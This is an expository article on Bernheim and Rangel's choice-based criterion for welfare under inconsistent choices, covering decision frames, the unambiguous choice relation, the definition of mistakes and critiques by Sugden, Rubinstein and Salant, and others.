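# Bernheim's unified framework for behavioral welfare economics

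## Welfare from inconsistent choices: Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, 2007 to 2015

Behavioral welfare economics studies how to judge whether people are better or worse off when their choices do not fit a single consistent set of preferences. It grew out of welfare economics and behavioral economics. Welfare economics compares policies by their effect on people's well-being, and for well over half a century economists have mostly inferred that effect from choices. If a person picks a salad over a sandwich, they count the salad as better for that person. Behavioral economics, which draws on psychology, has found many cases in which people choose differently although nothing they seem to care about has changed. In those cases, choices give policy advisers conflicting evidence about welfare.

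The economists B. Douglas Bernheim of Stanford and Antonio Rangel of Caltech proposed a criterion for judging welfare when a person's choices are inconsistent. It ranks one outcome above another where the choices agree and leaves the ranking ambiguous where they don't. *Toward Choice-Theoretic Foundations for Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2007) briefly summarized the theory, and *Beyond Revealed Preference*, a 2008 working paper that became a journal article in 2009, set it out in full. In "The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly" (2016), Bernheim grounded the idea differently and expanded its first step, in which the analyst sets aside choices that rest on a misunderstanding.

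### Revealed preference and decision frames

Revealed preference is the method of reading what a person wants, and what is good for them, from what they choose. Bernheim finds three premises underneath its use in standard welfare economics:

- Each of us is the best judge of our own well-being.
- Coherent, stable preferences govern our judgments.
- Our preferences guide our choices: when we choose, we seek to benefit ourselves.

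These premises are attractive in practice because they turn whether someone is better off, which sounds like a matter of opinion, into a factual question about what that person would choose. Suppose a policy will lead Norma, a character in Bernheim's examples, to eat a salad rather than a sandwich. Under the premises, whether this makes her better off depends on whether she would choose the salad over the sandwich, which an economist can find out.

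Suppose Norman has to order his lunch for a meeting a week away. He picks the salad if asked at 1 pm, when he has just eaten, and the sandwich if asked at 4 pm, when he is hungry. Both orders are for the same meal, and the hunger he feels while ordering will be long gone by the time he eats it. Either his preferences are not stable, or at least one of the orders failed to follow them. In both cases, a planner who must order for Norman, and who wants to order what he would choose, has to decide which of his two choices to follow.

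The time of ordering is a decision frame, meaning a condition that can change a person's choice but that the analyst assumes does not affect the person's well-being. One could dispute that assumption. Norman may care about what he orders and when he orders it, as well as what he eats. If so, "salad ordered at 1 pm" and "salad ordered at 4 pm" are different goods, and his choices are not inconsistent.

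But Norman's choices then no longer guide the planner, because when the planner places the order, Norman receives "salad ordered by the planner", which he has never chosen or turned down. Bernheim and Rangel contrast this with the color of a car, which stays the same whoever picks the car. They suggest treating a feature as part of the option if it would stay the same when someone else made the decision, and treating the conditions of choosing as the frame. This is a rule of convenience, and they admit analysts may draw the line between option and frame differently and reach other conclusions about welfare.

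### The unambiguous choice relation

The choice mapping C(X, f) is what a person picks from the options X when the frame is f. For Norman, C({salad, sandwich}, 1 pm) is the salad and C({salad, sandwich}, 4 pm) is the sandwich. Standard theory covers the special case in which f makes no difference and choices from different menus are consistent with one another.

The analyst must also choose the welfare-relevant domain, the set of decisions to accept as evidence of what is good for the person. Bernheim and Rangel take this domain as given for most of their analysis. Within it, they define the unambiguous choice relation, P*. They write x P* y when the person never chooses y while x is available, regardless of the frame or what else is on the menu.

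Bernheim illustrates the relation with fruit. Norma never chooses a pear, a banana or an orange when she could have an apple, and she never chooses an orange when she could have any of the others. Between a pear and a banana, she chooses the pear in some frames and the banana in others. P* therefore ranks the apple above the other three, and the pear and the banana above the orange, but it does not rank the pear against the banana. Swapping Norma's orange for any of the other fruits makes her better off. Swapping her pear for a banana has an ambiguous effect on her, and Bernheim advises accepting that ambiguity.

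A relation built this way never overrules a choice inside the domain. If Norma picks an option from a menu in an accepted frame, then nothing on that menu beats it under P*. Many other relations share this property, including the useless one that ranks nothing. Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* draws the most distinctions of any of them. The 2016 paper goes further and proves that P* is the only relation that meets three simple requirements.

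A less obvious consequence of respecting choice is that an option can be defensible as the best on a menu even when the person chose something else from it. Bernheim and Rangel illustrate this with a case loosely based on an experiment about jam. A shopper takes strawberry jam whenever it is offered with just one other flavor, but takes nothing when there are thirty flavors. Under P*, strawberry and nothing are both defensible best options from the menu of thirty. Nothing qualifies because the shopper chose it from that menu, and strawberry qualifies because the shopper chose it over every alternative, including nothing, when the menu was less overwhelming.

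### Why the relation cannot go round in a circle

P* cannot rank an apple above a pear, a pear above a banana and a banana above an apple, and the proof takes only a few lines. A welfare criterion that allowed such a cycle would be worthless for policy, since every option in the cycle would be worse than another.

Suppose P* had a cycle, with x₁ P* x₂, x₂ P* x₃, and so on up to xₙ P* x₁. If all n options are on one menu, the person must choose one of them. But each option ranks below another on the menu under P*, and x P* y means that the person never chooses y when x is available. So the person can't choose any of the options, which contradicts the requirement that they choose one.

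The argument requires the domain to include the menu that contains all the options. Bernheim and Rangel therefore assume that every non-empty finite set of options appears in the welfare-relevant domain under at least one frame, and that the person always chooses something. They use a three-option example to show what happens otherwise. A person picks a from {a, b}, b from {b, c} and c from {a, c}. If the domain contains only those pairs, P* cycles. If it also contains {a, b, c}, and the person picks a from that menu, then a and c have each been chosen while the other was available, so P* no longer ranks them against each other. P* still ranks a above b and b above c, so it has no cycle but isn't transitive.

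The proof that rules out cycles relies on choices from menus of three or more items, which limits how freely an analyst can discard choices. In 2016 Bernheim suggested that if the order of a list sways people only when it has three or more items, the analyst could keep just the choices between pairs. That may be sensible, but it discards the menus on which the proof relies, so the analyst would have to check that the pairwise choices contain no cycles.

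### From rankings to money

Most applied economists want a numerical measure of welfare. Suppose Norman has two tickets to a college football game, and the lowest price at which he would sell them varies with the frame but is always between $50 and $60. He would keep the tickets in every frame if offered $45 and sell them in every frame if offered $65. Having and using the tickets therefore improves his welfare by $50 to $60, and an analyst who follows P* does not look for a single true value within that range.

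The tickets also show why "unranked" is different from "equally good". The tickets are unranked against both $52 and $57. If they were as good as each amount, $52 would be as good as $57.

The same reasoning gives bounds on the value of a policy. Let y be money, or whatever good the analyst uses as a yardstick, and let x stand for everything else the consumer cares about. Suppose that in each frame f consumers act as if they were maximizing y + U(x, f). A policy moves a consumer from (x₀, y₀) to (x₁, y₁). In frame f, the amount of money that would exactly cancel the change is

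c(f) = (y₁ − y₀) + U(x₁, f) − U(x₀, f).

With one frame, c(f) is the ordinary measure of what the policy is worth. With several frames, it has several values, and Bernheim keeps the highest and lowest across the frames in the domain as the upper bound, c_A, and the lower bound, c_B. If more than c_A is taken away from the consumer in the new situation, they would choose the old situation in every frame, whereas if less than c_B is taken away, they would choose the new one in every frame.

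A policy that costs less than c_B is therefore definitely beneficial, and one that costs more than c_A is definitely harmful. Between those bounds, the choices don't settle whether the policy is beneficial. Suppose people act as if a service were worth $30 in one frame and $45 in another. Providing it is beneficial at $20 per person and harmful at $60, but the choices don't settle the matter at $40. Removing frames can only narrow the gap between the bounds or leave it unchanged. If good evidence justified excluding the $30 frame, both bounds would become $45, and the $40 service would count as an improvement.

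### Does it rank enough?

The worry is that the gap will usually be wide, because P* demands unanimity and a single contrary choice is enough to break a ranking. Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, argue that the relation is typically coarse and becomes coarser as the data grow. This is odd for an empirical method, since an economist who studies Norma in more frames can say less about what is good for her.

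Bernheim accepts that this will sometimes be a real problem. He replies that the ambiguity reflects the limits of what anyone knows, and that the remedy is better evidence about which choices should count. He also argues that large differences between frames do not always lead to large differences in policy conclusions, and his evidence is a study of American workplace pensions.

A 401(k) plan is a retirement account into which employees pay part of their wages. Employers set a default contribution rate that applies to anyone who doesn't pick another. Starting with work by Madrian and Shea in 2001, researchers found that changing the default, for example from 0% to 3%, affects employees' contributions much more than conventional tools such as taxes on capital income do. The reason is unclear. Workers may procrastinate, be inattentive, or treat the default as a psychological anchor. Which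 choices reveal what is good for the worker depends on the explanation. An earlier analysis by Carroll and colleagues (2009) assumed that workers procrastinate and foresee that they will, and it counted only choices made under full commitment and with no immediate consequences.

Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015), in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, considered several explanations of workers' behavior. They used observed choices to infer the choice mapping in the frame in which workers ordinarily decide, then used each explanation to extend the mapping to unobserved frames. If the explanation is procrastination, for instance, a relevant frame is one in which workers commit a day in advance to making their election. They used these mappings to calculate the welfare effects of different defaults, and the best default, under different assumptions about which frames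 count. Where the accepted frames gave conflicting results, they reported the range.

The frames conflicted badly. In the ordinary frame, workers act as if the average cost of opting out of the default were extremely high, while in most of the alternative frames that cost would be very small. The welfare results varied less widely because only the people who opt out bear the cost, and their as-if costs are much lower, on average, than those of people who keep the default.

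In a hypothetical group of 100 workers, 20 opt out of the default and act as if doing so cost them $50 each. The other 80 stay with the default and act as if opting out would cost them $2,000 each. The average as-if cost is $1,610, but only the 20 who opt out actually incur a cost, which averages $10 per worker across the whole group. Counting that cost in full rather than ignoring it therefore changes the total by only $10 per worker.

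The study's practical conclusions still depended on the theory. Bernheim and colleagues found reasonably robust grounds for setting the default contribution rate at either the highest rate the employer matches or, contrary to common wisdom, zero.

This answers the charge of coarseness well, but only in this setting, because the answer depends on who opts out. If a rule forced all 100 workers to make an election, everyone would bear the disputed cost, and it would matter a lot whether the average was $1,610 or close to nothing. The study also needed theories of behavior to fill in the unobserved frames, though it did not have to declare one of them correct.

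### The case for modeling the decision process

Other economists think the analyst should declare one of the conflicting choices correct, or at least try to. Rubinstein and Salant assume that a person has an underlying ranking of the options that reflects their welfare, and that some mental process distorts it on the way to behavior. The analyst makes a conjecture about the process, then looks for rankings that could have produced all the observed behavior. Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti took the same position in *Welfare Economics and Bounded Rationality* (2014), which contrasts "model-based" welfare analysis with the "model-less" kind.

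In Rubinstein and Salant's opening example, a person chooses from menus drawn from a, b and c, always presented in alphabetical order. On Mondays the person chooses c if it is available, and otherwise a. On Fridays the person chooses a if it is available, and otherwise c. P* ranks both a and c above b, but does not rank a and c against each other.

Suppose the person satisfices: they go through the options in order and take the first one that is good enough, or go back and take the best if none is. On Mondays the person comes to a first and passes it over for c, so a was not good enough and c must be better. On Fridays the person's standards are lower and they take a because it comes first, so that choice does not reveal whether a is better than c. The person also picks a over b on Mondays, when neither is good enough, so a must be better than b. Under this model the full ranking is c, then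 a, then b, whereas P* does not rank a and c.

A model can also contradict P* outright. In another of Rubinstein and Salant's examples, a person ranks four options twice, once as c, b, a, d and once as d, b, a, c. Both rankings put b above a, so P* does too. But suppose that whenever the person reverses two options that are far apart in the true ranking, they also reverse everything in between. Then the true ranking could be c, a, b, d, in which case the first report swaps the middle two options and the second reverses the whole list. It could also be d, a, b, c, with the two reports' errors switched. Rubinstein and Salant show that no other ranking fits, and both of these put a above b.

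How much this proves depends on where the model comes from. Rubinstein and Salant stress that such conjectures are testable, and to a degree they are. For example, the Monday choices rule out a satisficer who can't go back to earlier options, because that person would have ended up with b from the menu {a, b}. But passing the test is weak evidence for the satisficing model, because the data also fit the plain hypothesis that the person likes c best on Mondays and a best on Fridays.

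In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim (2008) objects to inferring well-being from choices mainly because, once unconventional explanations are allowed, many of them fit any given pattern of choices. The 2016 paper adds a case in which even agreement on the model would not help. Everyone accepts that people pick the option scoring highest on one scale from among those that clear a threshold on another. Norman thinks the first scale measures how noticeable an option is and the second how good it is, while Norma thinks the reverse. They therefore predict the same choices but disagree about welfare.

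Bernheim has a blunter answer to the outright reversals. Suppose an economist claims that Norman, who never orders salad, really prefers it but doesn't order it out of habit. If Norman would not order the salad in any setting, Bernheim is not prepared to believe that he would be better off with it by his own judgment. The same response could be made to the example with four options. One would want to see some circumstance, free of the supposed error, in which the person puts a above b.

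That reply seems right for a distortion invented to make a logical point, but it is harder to accept when the distortion is familiar. Dalton and Ghosal (2011), in *Behavioral Decisions and Welfare*, describe a person deciding whether to drink. Alcohol adds 1 to the person's welfare and being drunk subtracts 2, so drinking yields −1 and abstaining yields 0. But the person decides as if drinking would not change their state of mind. Whether they take themselves to be sober or drunk, a drink then looks like a gain of 1, so they always drink. Their choices are therefore consistent, and P* ranks drinking above abstaining.

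Economists have continued to build such a process into the analysis. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025), for example, assumes a particular form of bounded rationality and shows that price variation is then enough to identify welfare in choices between two options. Bernheim and Rangel's framework handles the drinker differently, by dropping the choice from the domain before applying P*. The justification for dropping it would have to come from evidence about what the drinker understood, not from the pattern of choices.

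## The 2016 paper: which choices count and which are mistakes

Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, sets out what an analyst would have to show before dropping a choice like the drinker's. In the title, "the good and the bad" are the objectives and welfare that economists infer from choices, and "the ugly" is the fact that choices conflict. In Step 1 of the framework, the analyst identifies the decisions that merit deference, which make up the welfare-relevant domain. In Step 2, the analyst uses the choices in that domain to build a welfare criterion, which turns out to be P*.

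### Direct and indirect judgments

A direct judgment is about outcomes that a person cares about for their own sake, while an indirect judgment is about things that lead to those outcomes. Suppose Norma may take one of two closed boxes. The red box holds apples and the yellow box holds pears. She once looked inside both, but she misremembers and thinks the yellow box holds bananas. She likes bananas more than apples and apples more than pears, so she takes the yellow box. Her direct judgment about fruit is sound, but her indirect judgment about the boxes is mistaken because she is wrong about what the yellow box holds.

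If Norma ultimately cares about how eating makes her feel, then fruit is also a means to an end and all her choices are indirect. Bernheim allows for this, because her choices between open boxes are still well informed as long as she knows what it is like to eat each fruit.

He argues that behavioral economics gives us reason to doubt some indirect judgments but no direct ones. Norma's life is her own, and only she has access to her experiences. If she prefers apples to pears knowing exactly what both are like, an economist who thinks she should prefer pears merely disagrees with her about what makes a good life. This leads Bernheim to replace the three premises of standard welfare economics with two:

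- Premise A: each of us is the best arbiter of our own well-being when our judgment is direct, or when it is indirect and correctly informed.
- Premise B: when we choose, we try to benefit ourselves by taking the option that we judge best for our well-being.

A critic could say that people reason so poorly that none of their indirect judgments can be trusted. Premise A would then be useless, because analysts would have no sound choices to learn from. Bernheim replies that research has found problems only in limited areas, so his case for deference depends partly on future research not finding more widespread problems.

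### Conflict without error

The new premises refer to judgments rather than preferences because Bernheim doubts that people have true preferences, meaning a complete, stable ranking that exists in their heads before they choose. He finds the psychologists' idea of constructed preference more convincing. At a given moment he may be troubled by a financial setback, happy about a success at work and irritated by a mosquito bite, without any overall sensation of well-being. He weighs these feelings against each other only when he has to choose or answer a question. The weights may depend on what the circumstances bring to mind, so even his direct judgments can vary.

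This argument relies heavily on introspection. Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, add some indirect support by noting that what people say they would choose differs systematically from what they actually choose. That would be surprising if people could consult a ranking they already had.

The dispute affects how an analyst interprets conflicting choices. If a person has one true ranking, at least one of two conflicting choices must be an error, but if people construct their judgments, both may be sound. For example, Bernheim and Taubinsky cite studies in which the weather at the time of choosing affects decisions that have no immediate consequences. They know of no objective grounds for deciding whether the rainy-day or the sunny-day choices are the biased ones. An analyst who believes in true preferences must still pick one set, while Bernheim's framework allows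 the analyst to keep both.

### Why choices and not reports of happiness

If a choice is a judgment that people construct on the spot, like an answer to a survey question about happiness, it's not obvious why the choice should count for more. Bernheim answers that the two have different purposes. When Norma chooses for herself, she weighs her experiences to select the option that will make her better off, which is also what a policy adviser wants to do. When she answers a survey, she is selecting words, and how she weighs her experiences depends on what she takes the words to mean.

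At a party, for instance, Norma says she would be happier drinking wine, but she takes a soda because she has to drive home. Her idea of "happier" leaves out something she cares about. A question about life satisfaction might cover more, but it would not specify how much weight to give each part of her life.

Numerical scales add another difficulty. People who have had a colostomy report being about as happy as everyone else, yet are often willing to pay large sums to reverse it. Bernheim suspects they have changed what they count as a typical score. In pilot surveys he ran with Jim Andreoni, very few people rated their current happiness below 4 on a 1-to-7 scale, although such ratings were common when people described their past.

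Bernheim still thinks people's reports of their own well-being can help predict choices. If people misjudge how a long commute will feel and choose their homes badly as a result, these reports can help an economist estimate where they would have chosen to live had they known.

### What makes a choice a mistake

Most studies implicitly define a mistake as a choice that goes against the person's true preferences. Even if such preferences exist, the definition is circular, because the analyst needs to know them to identify mistakes but can't learn them until after discarding the mistaken choices.

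Bernheim's definition avoids this with two conditions:

- The choice involves characterization failure: the person understands the options or their results in a way that conflicts with the information they have.
- The menu contains another option that the person would choose over this one in a setting without characterization failure.

Norma meets the first condition because she has seen inside the boxes and now misremembers. That alone does not make her choice a mistake, since she might like pears best and have picked the right box despite misremembering. But if she would take the red box after a second look, choosing the yellow one was a mistake, and a planner acting for her should pick the red one. The planner doesn't need to know that she expected bananas, only that she had forgotten the pears and would have chosen differently if she had remembered them.

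American visitors to the United Kingdom are sometimes injured because they look only to the left before stepping into the street, even though they know that traffic comes from the right. Bernheim's definition requires evidence that this is a mistake, however obvious it seems, because "obviously stupid" is not an objective test. The analyst would look for signs that the pedestrian misunderstood the situation, such as a remark that he thought it was safe to cross, and for evidence that people often cross streets out of habit. The analyst would also check that the pedestrian waits for traffic when he does look both ways. These facts justify discarding his choice without first assuming that he wants to stay alive.

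Bernheim and Taubinsky make explicit that, to call a choice a mistake, the analyst needs a second choice that conflicts with it and a characterization failure that affects only the first. Otherwise the conflict does not show which choice is wrong. Suppose Norman knows little about personal finance. Left alone he saves nothing, but after seeing advertisements with happy retirees on cruise ships he saves 10% of his income. He understands his options equally poorly in both cases, so Bernheim would drop both choices and look instead at what Norman does after a neutral adviser has explained the options and Norman has shown that he understands them. If Norman then saves 8%, and would choose saving 10% over saving nothing if those were his only options, the advertisements make him better off even though they taught him nothing.

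The definition also limits what an analyst can object to. Bernheim and Taubinsky describe a person who picks an action x from the available actions X to maximize u(g(x)), where g gives the outcome of each action and u expresses the person's judgment of outcomes. An analyst who thinks the choice was wrong must believe that the person misunderstood X, misunderstood g, failed to maximize, or had the wrong u. The first two count as characterization failure. The framework rules out objections to u because they are just disagreements about what is good.

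Failure to maximize is harder to handle, because an analyst usually can't detect it without knowing u. Suppose Norma plans to have salad for lunch but orders pizza at lunchtime. She may have failed to act on her own goal because her will was weak, or she may have had a different goal by then. Her choice of pizza therefore stays in the domain unless someone can show that she misunderstood something. Anyone who thinks weak will is common will find this too permissive.

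### Evidence of misunderstanding

To show characterization failure, an analyst needs evidence beyond the choices themselves. One source is research on attention, memory and learning. For example, voters tend to favor candidates near the top of a ballot, and eye-tracking could show whether they overlook the names further down.

Bernheim and Rangel used evidence of this sort in a 2004 analysis of addiction. A brain circuit called the mesolimbic dopamine system measures how strongly environmental cues correlate with the rewards that follow. Bernheim and Rangel cited research showing that addictive substances make this circuit malfunction and exaggerate those correlations. They concluded that choices made in the presence of drug-related cues involve characterization failure and should not count. This stretches the idea of misunderstanding, since an addicted person may still be able to describe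 a drug's effects accurately.

Bernheim insists that the conclusion applies only to addiction. Many economists treat impatient choices in general as errors and far-sighted ones as revealing what people truly want. He says one could just as well argue that people find happiness by living in the moment and overthink the future. He adds that, according to popular wisdom, people on their deathbeds regret working too much.

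Analysts can also identify mistakes by asking people factual questions about the decision they face. If Norma opens the yellow box and says she had forgotten that it contained pears, she has identified her mistake. Regret alone doesn't establish a mistake. If she says only that she would have been happier with apples, she may just be judging differently after the fact.

Such questions help even when nobody knows the true odds. Suppose Norma has just taken a physics test and will pay up to $60 for a security that pays $100 if she passed. She recalls passing 70% of her recent science tests, but she actually passed 90%. Once reminded of this, she will pay up to $80. If further questions turn up no other errors, only the $80 valuation counts. If she had turned down the security at $70, her faulty memory would have cost her $10.

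### The compound-interest experiment

Researchers can also find characterization failure by testing whether people understand a concept. Bernheim illustrates this with two assets. Asset A is a $10 investment that earns 6% a day, compounded daily, for 15 days. Asset B simply pays $24 in 15 days. The two are equivalent, because 10 × 1.06¹⁵ is about 23.97. Someone who ignored compounding would expect asset A to pay only $19.

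Let p* be the most Norman would pay for asset A and q* the most he would pay for asset B. If p* and q* differ, the description is affecting his choices. But this does not prove he is mistaken, because the two descriptions might bring different considerations to mind. So the analyst gives Norman a test on compound interest. If he fails it, the analyst has grounds to drop his choices about asset A and keep those about asset B.

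On that basis, each asset is worth q* to Norman, and the most he can lose when deciding whether to buy asset A is |q* − p*|. Suppose q* is $18 and p* is $14. If asset A costs just over $14, he turns down something worth $18 to him and loses almost $4. If p* were above q*, any loss would come from overpaying.

The expected loss depends on which prices he is likely to face. If every price within some range is equally likely, and the range includes both p* and q*, then

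expected loss = h(q* − p*)²/2,

where h is 1 divided by the width of the range. With prices between $0 and $20, Norman's expected loss is 16/40, or 40 cents. Because the gap is squared, halving it cuts the expected loss by three quarters. For other price distributions, the formula is a good approximation when the gap is small.

The 2016 paper describes an early version of the experiment, in which a lesson on compound interest improved people's knowledge and raised their valuations of assets like A but did not improve their welfare. In *Evaluating Deliberative Competence*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi (2022) compared a lesson that included practice and feedback with one that did not. Participants valued investments described in terms of compound interest and plain promises of the same payments, without learning that the two were equivalent. The lessons looked equally good on the usual measures,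 scores on a knowledge test and whether behavior moves in the desired direction. But only the lesson with practice and feedback reduced the average gap between the two valuations.

In a 2021 draft, Ambuehl and colleagues traced the other lesson's failure to the fact that it raised everyone's valuations, including those of people who already valued compound interest too highly. Suppose two people would each pay $18 for the plain promise, but one would pay $14 for the equivalent investment and the other $20. If a lesson adds $1 to both valuations of the investment, their average rises to the correct $18. But the first person's gap shrinks from $4 to $3 while the second's grows from $2 to $3, so the average gap is still $3.

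They also split the lesson in two. One group got mostly the rhetoric, including a line attributed to Einstein that compound interest is the most powerful force in the universe. This had largely the same effect on valuations as the full lesson but barely affected test scores. Another group got the substance without the rhetoric. Their test scores rose, but their valuations were largely unchanged. These results are strong evidence against judging financial education by test scores or by whether people value savings more.

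It is weaker evidence about the size of anyone's loss, because the draft treats any gap between the valuations as a misunderstanding, and the 2016 paper holds that a gap alone does not prove one. Ambuehl and colleagues partly address this with a way to test and correct for effects of a lesson that are unrelated to comprehension.

### The dispute over sales tax

A 2009 study by Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft has a similar structure. They found that shoppers buy less when the posted price includes sales tax than when the store adds the tax at the register, even though the total price is the same. In their welfare analysis, they assume that shoppers make mistakes when the posted price leaves out the tax.

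Bernheim considers this approach legitimate but says that characterization failure is "essentially asserted and not proven." Posting the tax may instead change what shoppers care about at that moment, for example by making them think about giving money to the government. The study's survey also found that shoppers leaving the store knew about the taxes, but people can know about a tax when asked and still not think of it at the shelf. Bernheim accepts that evidence of such inattention would justify the assumption.

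Suppose a shopper will pay up to $10.80 in total for an item when the store adds the tax at the register, but only $10.20 when the posted price includes it. If the analyst counts only the choice with the tax posted, a shopper who pays $10.50 has lost 30 cents. If both choices count, the item is worth between $10.20 and $10.80 to the shopper, so it is unclear whether buying it at $10.50 leaves the shopper better or worse off. Many economists think inattention is the more likely explanation, but under Bernheim's rules a choice that is probably a mistake still counts until someone provides evidence that it is one.

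### Why only P* will do

Once Step 1 is complete, the analyst needs a rule for ranking outcomes. Let x W y mean that x is better than y according to some such rule, W. Bernheim requires W to have three properties:

- Coherence: W contains no cycles.
- Respect for unambiguous choice: if, within the domain, the person never chooses y when x is available, then x W y.
- Consistency with the domain: if the person chooses x from a menu in a decision within the domain, then nothing on that menu is better than x according to W.

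P* has all three properties. It has no cycles as long as every menu appears in the domain under at least one frame. It respects unambiguous choice by definition. It is consistent with the domain because, if the person chooses x from a menu that contains y, then y P* x is false.

No rule other than P* has all three properties. If x P* y, then respect for unambiguous choice requires x W y. Conversely, if x W y, then consistency with the domain means the person never chooses y when the better option x is available, so x P* y. W and P* therefore agree on every pair of options. This half of the proof does not use coherence.

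Consistency with the domain excludes rules that the other requirements allow. Suppose Norma chooses a pear over a banana in nine frames and the banana in the tenth. A rule that ranks the pear above the banana and otherwise follows P* has no cycles and respects unambiguous choice. The consistency requirement excludes it because Norma once chose the banana when she could have had the pear. The same requirement prevents an analyst from using reports of happiness to break the tie in Step 2.

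Bernheim defends the requirement by pointing to Step 1. Anyone who says that Norma would have been better off with the pear is calling her choice of the banana a mistake. Step 1 was supposed to use any relevant evidence to remove every identifiable mistake, so a choice that survives it should stand. This argument is persuasive if each choice either is or is not an identifiable mistake. But evidence is often inconclusive, and an analyst may have reason to think that one of two choices is probably a mistake without being able to prove it.

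Bernheim and Taubinsky consider using probabilities of error to replace a range, such as $50 to $60 for Norman's football tickets, with a single expected value. They object that this assumes that true preferences exist and that nobody has an objective method for estimating the probabilities. Counting how often a person makes each choice doesn't provide them, since the frames that cause errors may be more common than those that don't. The same caution applies to the nine frames in which Norma picks the pear. These objections show that partial evidence of error would be hard to use, but not that it is worthless, and the uniqueness of P* depends on leaving it out of Step 2.

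## Objections and replies, 2016 to 2025

Many behavioral economists try to work out what a person would have chosen if nothing had impaired their reasoning, and then judge policies by that choice. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden argue that this method relies on an implausible picture of the mind, and they consider Bernheim and Rangel's approach close to preference purification.

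### The inner rational agent

Their main targets are the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who recommend "nudges", which steer people toward better choices by changing how options are presented. Thaler and Sunstein want to make people better off "as judged by themselves". They count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

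Infante and colleagues ask why anyone's choices would become consistent once those limits were gone. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all published information, but is otherwise like an ordinary man called Joe. In a cafeteria, Joe is more likely to take the cream cake when it is displayed prominently on the counter. A prominent cake may also catch SuperReasoner's eye and make him want it. None of his extra abilities would prevent that, even though he knows all about the cake and could easily resist it.

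Anyone who expects SuperReasoner to choose consistently in effect assumes that each person has an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, surrounded by a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. Infante and colleagues object that nobody has explained how this inner agent reasons. Sugden developed the objection in a 2018 book, *The Community of Advantage*. Psychologists can use attention to explain both why someone takes cake from one counter and why they take fruit from another, so calling one of these choices an error adds nothing to the explanation.

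In one experiment, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who were first given the mug and could then sell it valued it at $7.12. The gap looks irrational, but it does not show whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 too high. Infante and colleagues do accept that some choices are mistakes, such as a household paying the higher of two suppliers' prices for identical energy. Prices rank those offers objectively, but nothing comparable ranks a mug against money.

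### How far the charge reaches Bernheim

Infante and colleagues based their criticism on Bernheim and Rangel's early papers. They thought the method resembled purification because it deletes choices that people made with impaired reasoning.

But the ranking that follows does not require an inner rational agent, because Bernheim denies that people have true preferences and allows accepted choices to conflict. If SuperReasoner takes cake from one counter and fruit from another, and understands both choices, then P* does not rank cake against fruit. If one person gave both median answers about the mug and understood both questions, Bernheim would put its value at $3.12 to $7.12. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden conceded that this part of the method does not involve an inner rational agent. Sugden (2023) still lists Bernheim and Rangel among the proponents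 of behavioral welfare economics, though "with qualifications".

The remaining dispute is over Step 1, which removes mistakes. If Joe picks y while misunderstanding his options, but x when he understands them, Bernheim favors x. Sugden calls this purification because it appeals to what Joe would have picked the first time if he had reasoned correctly. Sugden accepts the result in simple cases, such as Norma forgetting which fruit is in which box, but he worries about cases where the correct reasoning is harder to identify.

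### Mistakes about facts and changes in what matters

Bernheim (2021), in *In defense of behavioral welfare economics*, answered that his notion of error covers only matters of fact or logic. It involves no judgment about what a person should want, so it doesn't require a rational agent who wants the right things.

The philosopher Johanna Thoma gave a fuller defense in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2021). She agrees with Sugden that most purification fails, and she explains why with a dilemma. If the purified preferences already exist in a person's mind, then every inconsistent choice goes against the person's own better judgment, which is hard to believe. If they are only the preferences a person would have under ideal conditions, they may have little to do with what the person wants now. For example, someone who knew everything might not want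 to read, but an ignorant person could still benefit from books.

Thoma's solution is to ground welfare in desires about the attributes of options, such as the taste, cost and healthiness of a snack. People form an overall preference by weighing these desires, and can make mistakes in doing so. But there may be no single correct way to weigh them.

Suppose an apple scores 3 for health and 2 for taste, a cake scores 1 and 4, and a stale biscuit scores 1 and 1. The apple and the cake both beat the biscuit if health and taste both count. Whether the apple beats the cake depends on which counts more. If a customer sometimes picks the apple and sometimes the cake, both choices may be reasonable ways of weighing the same desires, and P* correctly leaves the two foods unranked. Thoma adds that the analyst should leave options unranked when evidence of a mistake is weak, since overruling people requires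 strong proof.

Sugden replied that the desires themselves may depend on context. In an exchange with Sunstein, he discusses Thomas, who prefers to have an operation when he focuses on its benefits but not when he focuses on its risks. Thomas's judgment of what would make him better off changes along with his choice, so it can't determine how a doctor should describe the operation.

This is a serious problem for Thaler and Sunstein, who need Thomas's own judgment to decide which way to nudge him, but less so for Bernheim, who already accepts that direct judgments vary. If Thomas understands the operation in both cases, P* does not rank the operation.

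Step 1 can still misclassify a choice as a mistake, because correcting a misunderstanding may also change what a person is thinking about. Suppose Norma looks into the boxes again, and the smell of the apples makes her want one. Her new choice then reflects both better information and a new appetite. An analyst would call her first choice a mistake, even if she would have stuck with it had someone simply told her what the boxes contained. To guard against this, the analyst can correct the misunderstanding in several ways and check that the choice changes each time.

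### Does a rate of return describe an investment just as well?

Sugden's most specific argument concerns the compound-interest experiment. For participants who misunderstood compounding, the researchers trusted valuations of a plain promise, such as $24 in 15 days, over valuations of the equivalent investment, $10 earning 6% a day for 15 days.

Sugden objects that a final sum and a rate of return are both correct summaries of the same cash flow, like descriptions in two languages, and that investment firms use both. He also doubts that Norma, who has no training in finance, first works out what the investment will pay and then adjusts for the delay. If she doesn't, she may not have a belief about the payment for an analyst to correct, and her ignorance of a formula would not show which of her valuations is wrong.

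The comparison with languages can be used against Sugden. An English menu and a French menu may be equally accurate, but a diner who reads only English can order badly from the French one. Norma can tell what she will receive from "$24 in 15 days", but not from "6% a day" unless she can compound. The 6% applies to the $10, not to the price she pays, so it isn't the return on her own money. If she pays $14, her return is about 3.7% a day, which she can calculate only after working out the $24.

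Sugden's argument still has some force, because Norma's valuation of the plain promise may also depend on her failure to see something that matters to her. If she will pay at most $18 for $24 in 15 days, she is requiring a return of about 1.9% a day, which would multiply her money more than a thousandfold in a year. If she knew this, she might pay more.

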